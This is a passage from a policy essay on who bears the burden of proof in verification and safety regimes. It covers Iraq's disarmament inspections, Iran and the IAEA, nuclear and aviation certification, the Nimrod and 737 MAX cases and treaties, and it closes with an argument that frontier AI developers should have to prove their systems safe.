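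In December Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, which mostly repeated its old declarations. Inspectors then searched for less than four months and found no stockpiles. They did find a violation by comparing Iraq's own test data with the 150 km limit on missile range. A new missile, the Al Samoud 2, had flown further. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy these missiles, and Iraq had scrapped about 70 by the time the inspectors left.

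There was no such test for the missing chemical agents. In February 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraqi documents had left about 1,000 tonnes unexplained. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but he could not rule it out. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), dated 6 March, ran to 173 pages. Two weeks later the United States, Britain and their allies invaded.

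The United States and Britain invaded Iraq without a new Security Council resolution authorising force. They argued that Iraq's breach of resolution 687 had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to fight Iraq over Kuwait. France and Russia, among others, rejected this argument. The legal case for war thus rested partly on Iraq's failure to show that it had disarmed.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with access to military sites, documents and captured officials. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, according to its final report in 2004. It did find some chemical shells from before 1991, but judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, much as Iraq had claimed. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to be able to make such weapons again once sanctions ended.

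### Why Iraq could not clear itself

Iraq had broken many rules, but it was telling the truth about the main charge in 2003. It could not prove this, partly because of how it had disarmed. If nobody recorded a bomb before it was blown up, the fragments could have come from one bomb or several. Chemical agents poured away or burned in 1991 left even less to measure.

Whether missing records should count against a state depends on whether an honest state would have them. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a state has kept its weapons, and the state cannot prove that it destroyed them. If nine in ten states that had disarmed could supply such proof, the inspectors should raise their estimate to about 91%. If only one in ten could, because such states typically destroyed their weapons in secret and kept poor records, the estimate should rise only to about 53%. In his remark about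 mustard gas, Blix assumed something close to the first case, but Iraq was closer to the second.

The inspectors had good reason to think that more records existed. Iraq had repeatedly claimed that documents were lost or had never existed, and then either Iraq produced them or inspectors found them. These earlier lies made Iraq's true statements less credible. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls proving a negative, in many cases, a "mission impossible", and describes how it became almost impossible for Iraq to offer evidence that would remove the suspicion that it was hiding still more material.

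Iraq may also have wanted some doubt to remain. In *After Non-Detection, What?*, Friend (2003) suggested that Saddam had bluffed to keep his prestige and deter an attack. Friend, a former American defence official, offered this as a hypothesis within months of the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group's interviews later gave it some support, since Saddam had worried about looking weak to Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. A government in this position has to convince inspectors that it is disarmed without convincing its enemies, which is hard because the inspectors report in public.

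It was also unclear what Iraq would gain by proving compliance. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. UNMOVIC thought Iraq had concluded that sanctions would continue however much it cooperated. The Council had not set a standard of proof either. UNSCOM drew up a list of priority issues in June 1998, but cautioned that even resolving all of them would not amount to a full accounting.

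### South Africa and the uranium it kept

South Africa proved that it had disarmed, which Iraq could not do, although both countries had disarmed in secret and destroyed evidence. South Africa had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose the weapons until March 1993, after his government had destroyed most of the documents on their design.

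South Africa had melted down the highly enriched uranium from its nuclear devices and kept it, so IAEA inspectors could measure it. The enrichment plant's operating records let them estimate how much it could have produced and compare that estimate with the stock. The work took about two years. Inspectors also visited the former weapons buildings, interviewed staff and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The government invited them to go anywhere at any time, within reason. The IAEA found no sign that the declaration was incomplete, although it could not prove that nothing was missing.

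Inspectors had reasons to believe South Africa that they did not have for Iraq. The war in neighbouring Angola was ending, apartheid was collapsing and the government wanted to rejoin the world economy, so South Africa gained more from showing that it had no weapons than from leaving the matter in doubt. Unlike Iraq, it had also not spent years misleading inspectors inside the country.

Nuclear material also suits this kind of proof, because a state that gives up a bomb still has the uranium to show inspectors. Successful chemical disarmament often leaves nothing behind. An order to delete an AI model would raise a problem more like Iraq's, because inspectors could watch a developer erase the files and still not know whether anyone had kept a copy.

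Cooperation can mislead inspectors too. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programmes, invited inspectors in and had their declarations accepted. Libya renounced its chemical weapons in 2003, but in 2011, after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, the new authorities reported several hundred mustard-filled munitions that his government had never declared.

### Iran's unexplained uranium

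The IAEA asked Iran a more specific question: where had the uranium found at undeclared sites come from, and where was it now? In 2019 its inspectors sampled Turquzabad, a site near Tehran that Iran had never declared as nuclear, and found particles of processed uranium. They later found particles at other undeclared sites. Iran denied having undeclared material and suggested that saboteurs might have left the particles, but the agency did not find its explanations credible.

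Iran, unlike Iraq, had to explain something inspectors had already found. Explaining a particular trace is much easier than showing that a large country contains no hidden weapons, at least for a government that knows what happened and is willing to disclose it.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution cited Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to give the agency "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted uranium or was building a bomb, but it said that the Director General's inability to assure it that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. A few days later the Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make a nuclear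 weapon.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Israel had been preparing the attack since well before the vote, so the vote did not cause it. The bombing prevented a visit that inspectors had planned for 13 June to a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on the day of the vote. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

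The Board also waited fifteen months before sending its finding to the Security Council. When the Board debated the referral in September 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) described it as completing a procedural step that the agency's Statute required.

### Sanctions that returned by default

The UN sanctions on Iran had already returned through a different process. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 and lifted the sanctions imposed by six earlier resolutions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits.

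Resolution 2231 included a "snapback" mechanism. A state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the UN sanctions lifted. If it adopted nothing, the old sanctions returned. Britain, France and the United States could each veto such a resolution, so Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning.

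Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

Nine members had opposed continued relief. That would have been enough votes to impose sanctions under the usual procedure, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution. The default mattered because snapback restored sanctions without a new decision that either country could veto.

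This formally settled the result, but Russia and China denied that the sanctions were legally back in force, and the UN still needed governments to apply them. A year later, Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reported that the committee could not function. Resolution 2231 kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but it did not protect their enforcement in the same way.

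### Inspections after the bombing

Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since the attacks.

Inspectors regained some access at first. In November 2025, the IAEA told its Board that it had carried out inspections at many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June seemed to promise more inspections, but the two sides read it differently. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while an Iranian diplomat insisted that this could happen only after a final deal (Associated Press, *Dispute over nuclear inspections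 shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*, 2026).

By November 2026 the inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Their only recent inspections had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (quoted in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, Hürriyet Daily News). This wording closely follows paragraph 19 of the model agreement, which allows the Board to act on such doubt alone.

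The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say no technical obstacle prevents inspections. Iran blames its attackers. Its ambassador to the IAEA argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. In September, Iran had called normal inspections under attack "materially impracticable", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

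The demand on Iran has a much firmer basis than many of the demands on Iraq. Inspectors had measured Iran's uranium before they lost track of it, whereas nobody knew whether Iraq's extra anthrax had ever existed. It is fair to ask Iran where the uranium is, but its silence is weak evidence that it has diverted the uranium to a weapon. A government that had left everything under the rubble might also refuse to give a location, because the answer could help its enemies choose their next targets. Iraq had similar fears about UNSCOM, which relied on governments for staff and intelligence. Iraq accused it of spying for them.

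Pressing Iran harder might also end the inspections. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (October 2026) described Iran as undecided about staying in the treaty that requires them.

### Rival lessons from Iraq

UNMOVIC's inspectors concluded that proving the negative was "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Critics of the war can also argue that a reversed burden spares an accuser from having to find a weapon, so a government that already wants to invade can point to any gap in the accounts. Friend doubted that the American claims were simply cynical, since real plotters would have arranged for searchers to "find" something. But the critics' argument does not depend on bad faith. A sincere government could make the same mistake, because the rule never required it to confirm its belief by finding a weapon.

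Defenders of the reversed burden can cite what inspectors achieved under it. By Friend's count, UNSCOM destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agents. Iraq eventually admitted to VX and biological weapons programmes that it had denied. Senior Iraqis later told the UN that the inspections had also deterred them from restarting banned work.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the burden of proof. Tucker noticed that Iraq's declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because Iraq admitted what it thought inspectors already knew. Iraq first named only ten scientists in its biological programme. UNSCOM noticed the list had no middle managers, kept looking and eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. Detective work like this produced many of the admissions. The burden of proof contributed by preventing Iraq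 from ending the inspections whenever the inspectors ran out of proof.

If UNSCOM had accepted in 1994 the rule that Iraq proposed in 1998, it might have cleared Iraq while Al Hakam, the country's main biological weapons factory, was still standing. UNSCOM blew up the factory in 1996. By 1998, the same rule would have led UNSCOM to the right conclusion about stockpiles. But the inspectors could not tell that the facts had changed, because Iraq was making much the same denials as before.

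The strongest case against blaming the burden of proof itself comes from the last months before the war. Blix distinguished between "unaccounted for" and "exists", but political leaders did not. The Los Angeles Times reported that on the day Blix asked for better accounts, Tony Blair, the British prime minister, said he had "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. If Iraq's failure to prove compliance had led only to more inspections, the error would have done far less harm.

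On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. But Iraq had readmitted his inspectors only under threat of invasion, and UNMOVIC considered military pressure necessary for inspections to work. By March the United States and Britain had assembled a large army on Iraq's borders to supply that pressure, and they were unwilling to keep it waiting.

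## How regimes that require proof of safety work

Iraq had to prove facts about weapons it had already destroyed, whereas a company applying for a reactor licence has to prove that a plant it has not yet built will be safe. Engineers can therefore design the plant so that its safety is easier to demonstrate. Failure is also much less serious, because a company that cannot make its case loses time and money and the reactor stays unbuilt.

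### From application to operation

In proceedings before the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), "the applicant or the proponent of an order has the burden of proof" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise, according to the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*. A company that wants to build or run a reactor is the applicant, so it has the burden. If the NRC's staff later want to order changes at a licensed plant, they have the burden because they are proposing the order.

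The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the requirements, and the company responds with a safety analysis report that describes the plant and its site, lists possible accidents and calculates their consequences. NRC engineers then send written questions and may run their own calculations. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the application, and opponents of the plant can contest it at a hearing.

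If the company succeeds, its licence comes with conditions, such as a limit on how long the reactor may keep running with an emergency pump out of service. NRC inspectors work at every nuclear power plant, and the operator must report serious equipment failures. A licence normally lasts 40 years, after which the operator has to apply again to continue.

Applicants to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must use some combination of analysis, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience to show that safety features will work. In a final rule of October 2026, the NRC also let them rely on an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. They must still explain how it satisfies the NRC's rules and account for any changes to the design or site. The rule carries out an order in which President Donald Trump told the NRC not to revisit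 risks that those departments had already addressed. The applicant still bears the burden of proof, but the NRC's reviewers have less room to challenge part of the evidence.

### How safe a reactor must be

Wasil and colleagues, who used nuclear power as one of their models for affirmative safety, wrote that a reactor design must be shown to have an expected rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Core damage means the fuel overheats badly enough to start breaking down or melting.

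The figure is real, but meeting it is not a condition for a licence. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the commissioners in 1990 called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the NRC's own regulations. But they decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The legal test is whether a plant gives the public "adequate protection", a phrase that Congress used in 1954 and left undefined. The NRC presumes that a plant provides this protection if it meets the regulations.

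Much of an applicant's proof therefore consists of showing that its design follows detailed engineering rules. The regulator takes on the harder question of whether plants that follow the rules are safe enough. It judges this mainly by two health objectives from 1986. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, a reactor may add a yearly risk of at most 5 in 10 million. The second objective applies the same percentage to cancer deaths among people living within ten miles.

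The NRC also wanted large releases of radioactive material to happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but it chose that frequency before defining a "large release". Its staff spent several years trying to write a definition. They found that any definition combined with that frequency would be far stricter than the health objectives, and in 1993 the commissioners let them stop.

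Even the core damage benchmark allows for accidents. A hundred reactors that just met it would average one core damage accident per century. The world's record has been worse. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, at least five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage (one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record is a reason to be cautious about the calculations for any particular new plant, but it does not refute them, because it includes old designs and a Soviet type very unlike American reactors.

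American regulators licensed reactors for about two decades before anyone could estimate a reactor's overall risk. According to the NRC's history, the first method for doing so for a reactor of the usual type came from a study in 1975. Before then, reviewers assumed that certain severe accidents would happen, made pessimistic assumptions about them and checked whether several layers of protection would contain the damage. A regulator can demand proof of safety without a numerical threshold, as these reviewers did, but nobody then knew how much risk the public was accepting.

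The standard that applicants must meet remains unsettled. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, criticises the rule in *Part 53* for not defining a single, transparent standard of acceptable safety. This gives applicants flexibility but leaves them unsure how much they have to prove. In September the NRC proposed a broader overhaul that would also cover existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). A government can make licensing much easier or harder by changing that standard, without changing who has the burden of proof.

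### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft certification uses numbers more directly. A manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, and must show that the design meets the rules. For large airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, links the acceptable probability of a failure to the harm it could do:

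| Severity of the failure | Possible effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure goes back to the Anglo-French airliner Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen less than once in 10 million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the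 total, one in a billion hours.

The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a manufacturer cannot comply by arguing that one vital part is extremely reliable. The FAA allows a few narrow exceptions for failures that it accepts will not realistically happen.

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours through flight testing. Even with no failures, a test must last about three times the target interval between failures to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below the target. Here that means about 3 billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a thousand years.

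Manufacturers instead calculate the figure from failures that are common enough to measure. The FAA gives the example of a catastrophe that requires two failures. The first stays hidden until maintenance staff find it, and is present one thousandth of the time. The second happens once in a million flight hours. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per flight hour.

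Reactor engineers do similar calculations. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.03 times a year, all its backup generators fail in one of every thousand such outages, and in a tenth of those cases nobody restores power in time to cool the fuel. This sequence damages the core 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000003 times a year, or three times in a million years. Analysts add up the frequencies of many such sequences and compare the total with 1 in 10,000.

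### When the numbers can be trusted

These calculations are persuasive because many of their inputs are well understood. Physicists can predict how much heat reactor fuel gives off after a shutdown, and engineers can measure how quickly a crack grows in metal. Manufacturers have records of how often pumps, valves and sensors fail. A new airliner also shares many components with aircraft that have flown for decades, although the manufacturer has to show that the old record applies to the new design.

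The weak point is often the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, the pair will fail together about once in 10 million hours. That rate is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA therefore tells applicants to search for shared causes, including leaks, fires and maintenance errors.

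At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. Nuclear engineers knew how to analyse floods, but that could help only if someone took the risk of this one seriously. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the accident, which let safety problems persist while the industry complied with formal procedures.

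Regulators put limited trust in the numbers. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee warned of a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk, because data vary and any analysis leaves something out. The FAA treats meeting the one-in-a-billion figure as evidence that a design complies, but not necessarily as enough evidence. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the calculation alone cannot establish compliance. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under the whole method, including the ban on single failures, have proved acceptably safe over half a century of service.

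The FAA does not ask for a failure probability for two parts of an aircraft, one of which is the crew. It considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes, so it lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly to a warning if the warning is easy to recognise and the response is not too demanding.

Complex software can have too many possible states for anyone to test them all, so applicants rely on "development assurance". They document what the software must do, check that the requirements are complete and trace each one through to the finished program, with stricter checks where an error would do more harm. Kierans and colleagues argue that such records allow regulators to audit the work and have not stifled innovation in aviation. The records show that engineers worked carefully, but they do not give the probability that the software will fail. A safety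 case for a frontier AI model would face this difficulty on a much larger scale.

### The Nimrod safety case

Contractors completed a safety case for Britain's fleet of Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft about eighteen months before one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The fire started shortly after the aircraft refuelled in the air. The aircraft then exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400°C, in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system.

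The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the review found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been properly dealt with.

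The inquiry found that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes its conclusion that this assumption had reduced the work to a "tick-box" exercise. Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire, the arithmetic used for the billion-hour target gives 95% confidence only that such fires happen less than once in 100,000 hours. The Nimrods were also ageing and flying more demanding missions than before, so their past record had become a poorer guide.

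Haddon-Cave saw the same faults in other military safety cases. The people who wrote them tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, and they argued that an aircraft was safe without examining why it might be unsafe. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the right process but not whether their argument was any good. He noted that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases.

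These are serious objections to affirmative safety, since a developer with the burden of proof has every reason to collect favourable evidence. Criminal courts also expect one-sided arguments, but each side there has an opponent whose job is to attack its case. The Nimrod safety case lacked an effective opponent. It also concerned an aircraft already in service, so rejecting the case would have meant grounding a fleet that the armed forces were using in a war. On paper the Nimrod had to be proved safe, but in practice it kept flying by default.

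Haddon-Cave's review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", to remind the people writing them that their task was to manage risk and not to assume safety. He wanted the cases to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger, and he wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to have a major part in writing them. He endorsed advice from safety researchers at the University of York that writers should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is needed. One of the researchers, Tim Kelly, warned that organisations often had people who could build a safety case but lacked people who could challenge one.

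Another recommendation was to stop outsourcing safety cases to industry and have the regulator or the armed forces write them. This would involve people who know how the aircraft is used, but a regulator that writes a safety case may be less willing to find fault with it. According to a statement issued in December 2009, the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. The British military still uses safety cases, and its manual *MASSC Issue 3* now has a chapter on pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. The ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a list of the shortcomings the review found.

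It is hard to say whether these reforms have made safety cases more reliable. The research paper *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* raises the more basic question of which research methods could show that safety cases are effective.

### Proof between states

In all these examples, a company or a branch of the armed forces had to satisfy an authority in its own country. International treaties that require some form of prior approval mostly leave the decision to national authorities too.

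Under Article 31 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which governs international civil aviation, every aircraft that flies internationally needs a certificate of airworthiness from the state where it is registered. That state usually relies on the type certificate issued by the country where the aircraft was designed. Article 33 requires other members to recognise the airworthiness certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the minimum standards and audits how well states enforce them, but it does not certify aircraft.

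An American airline does not have to prove to France that its aircraft is safe before landing in Paris, because the manufacturer has already satisfied the American regulator and France must normally accept the result. If France doubts that result, the burden of proof is on France. France has more freedom when a French airline wants to register a new foreign model, because French and European authorities can then examine the design themselves.

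The 1996 London Protocol, on dumping waste at sea, comes closer to affirmative safety. Its predecessor, the London Convention of 1972, banned a list of especially harmful substances and let states issue permits for the rest. The Protocol instead requires members to prohibit all dumping except of materials named in an annex, such as dredged sediment, fish waste and old ships, and even these need a permit. Applicants must describe the waste, consider alternatives such as recycling, and assess the likely effects at the chosen site. If a waste can't be characterised well enough to assess its effects, it must not be dumped.

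The applicant makes its case to a national authority, usually in the country where the ship loads the waste. Members report the permits they issue to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, which does not approve them in advance. The default against dumping is therefore strict, but each state judges its own applicants.

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, puts the duty on the exporting state itself. Before the state permits the export of a wild animal or plant on the convention's two main lists, its scientific authority must advise that the export will not harm the survival of the species. For species on the stricter list, which covers those threatened with extinction, the importing state must also issue a permit and be satisfied that the purpose is not primarily commercial. For species on the other list, the importing state can usually rely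 on the exporting state's permit, although the convention allows it to set stricter rules.

An exporting state may earn money from the trade it is judging. The CITES Review of Significant Trade is a partial remedy. CITES committees pick out worrying cases and ask the exporting state for the basis of its finding. If the answer is inadequate, the Standing Committee can recommend that all members stop buying the species from that country. The state then has to persuade an international body, but usually after trade has begun. When members decide which species to protect, the burden falls on those seeking protection. A species goes onto either main list only if two thirds of the members voting agree, and until then CITES does not restrict trade in it.

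| Treaty | What must be shown | Who decides | What the international body does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention | The aircraft is airworthy | The state that registers it | Sets minimum standards and audits states |
| London Protocol | Dumping a permitted type of waste is acceptable | The national permit authority | Receives reports on permits |
| CITES | The export will not harm the survival of the species | The exporting state, and the importing state too for the most threatened species | Can review findings and recommend a halt to trade |

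No international body issues the approval in any of the three. Nuclear power is similar. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, states submit reports on their reactors for other members to review, but the IAEA does not license the reactors. Under these regimes, someone must prove safety to a government, and other countries are then expected to trust that government's decision.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

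That trust broke down in March 2019, two years after the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically, and a false reading from one sensor could set it off. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. As a result, neither the ban on catastrophic single failures nor the one-in-a-billion limit applied to it.

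In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA ordered changes to the flight manual and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157.

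China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The British regulator said it was acting as a precaution because it did not yet have enough information from the flight recorder. The same day, Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the aircraft. He added that no other aviation authority had provided data that would warrant action.

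There was little evidence about the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. The British regulator treated this as a reason to stop flights until it knew more, while the FAA treated it as a reason to let them continue. Before certification, the same doubts would have kept the aircraft on the ground in the United States too, because Boeing would have had to resolve them. After certification, the burden shifted to the FAA. Under American rules, the agency issues an airworthiness directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design.

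After the second 737 MAX crash, it was reasonable to ask Boeing for fresh proof of safety, and waiting for the FAA to establish that the two crashes had the same cause put passengers at risk. Modern airliners have about one fatal accident in several million flights, and the 737 MAX had suffered two in fewer than a million. Both aircraft were nearly new, both crashed soon after take-off, and the FAA already knew of a dangerous fault in the design. There is still a case for making certificates hard to suspend in general. Airlines could hardly operate if regulators grounded a model after every unexplained crash, and mutual recognition would mean little if any state could set it aside on a suspicion.

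The other governments could ground the 737 MAX without proving that the American certificate was wrong. Article 9 of the Chicago Convention lets a state temporarily restrict flights over its territory in the interest of public safety, provided it treats aircraft of all nationalities alike. On 13 March Canada grounded the plane after studying satellite tracking data, and the United States did so a few hours later, citing that data and new evidence from the crash site.

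The burden then moved back to Boeing, which had to show that its redesigned software was safe before the aircraft could carry passengers again. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators carried out their own review and test flights before clearing the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Congress also tightened certification in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows Congress's instruction that applicants clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

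## The argument for making frontier AI developers prove safety

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, regulators disagreed about what to do while they lacked evidence. An international agreement on frontier AI would have to settle this in advance. The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers has four premises:

1. Wrongly allowing a dangerous AI system may do far more harm than wrongly stopping a safe one.
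2. The developer holds most of the evidence about its system, so its silence should count against it.
3. AI systems can do serious harm even if nobody breaks a rule.
4. Inspectors may discover a violation too late to prevent the harm.

The conclusion is that developers should have to show that a system is acceptably safe before they go ahead with it.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability p that a training run is dangerous. Let B be the benefit people lose if the regulator wrongly refuses the run, and H the harm they suffer if it wrongly allows it. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because refusal is a mistake only if the run is safe. Allowing the run has an expected cost of pH. Refusing is therefore the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

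p > B / (B + H)

If approving a dangerous system would do as much harm as refusing a safe one, the regulator should refuse when the probability of danger is above 50%. If it would do 999 times as much harm, the regulator should refuse when that probability is above 0.1%.

Page (1983) derived an equivalent rule for chemicals in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, using the example of an anti-nausea drug that might cause birth defects. Ten million pregnant women each gain $30 from the drug after costs, for a total benefit of $300 million. If the drug is harmful, it also injures 1,000 children at a cost of $1 billion, which leaves a net harm of $700 million. The court should therefore reject the drug if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 300/(300 + 700), or 30%. A court that thought the drug 45% likely to be harmful should rule against it, although the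 ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" would favour the manufacturer.

Page applied the 30% limit to a thousand such drugs, 300 with a 10% chance of harm, 500 with a 40% chance and 200 with an 80% chance. The rule stops 700 drugs, 340 of them harmless, and lets through 30 harmful ones. At his prices, these mistakes cost $123 billion. A 50% limit would stop only 40 harmless drugs but let through 230 harmful ones, at a cost of $173 billion. The 30% limit makes 100 more mistakes but costs $50 billion less, because stopping a harmless drug costs less than letting through a harmful one.

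Violation-based oversight can set a much higher limit than the error-cost rule. Suppose inspectors may stop a training run only if they are at least 95% certain of a breach, and that in this case a breach and a danger are the same thing. If H is 999 times B, the error-cost rule would stop the run at any probability above 0.1%. Between 0.1% and 95%, the error-cost rule would therefore stop the run, while violation-based oversight would allow it. At a 5% probability of danger, for example, allowing the run has an expected loss of about 50B, while refusing it has an expected loss of less than 1B. A 95% limit would minimise expected loss only if a false alarm were 19 times as harmful as a missed danger.

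Strictly speaking, this is an argument about the standard of proof. An agreement could leave the burden with inspectors but let them stop a run by showing a 0.1% chance of danger, which would have almost the same effect as making the developer show that the run is 99.9% likely to be safe. Who has the burden matters more when nobody can agree on a probability. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may span a very broad range. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety and erring on the side of caution when data are scarce.

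Disagreement among specialists can be a reason for caution. Suppose the limit on a run's risk is 0.1%, and of ten equally credible specialists, six put the risk at one in a million and four put it at one in a hundred. Most of them think the risk is below the limit, but the average of their estimates is 0.4%, four times the limit. Page pointed out that a court in this position would be too lenient if it asked only whether the risk was more likely than not to be below the limit. The expected harm depends on the average, which a few high estimates can raise a lot.

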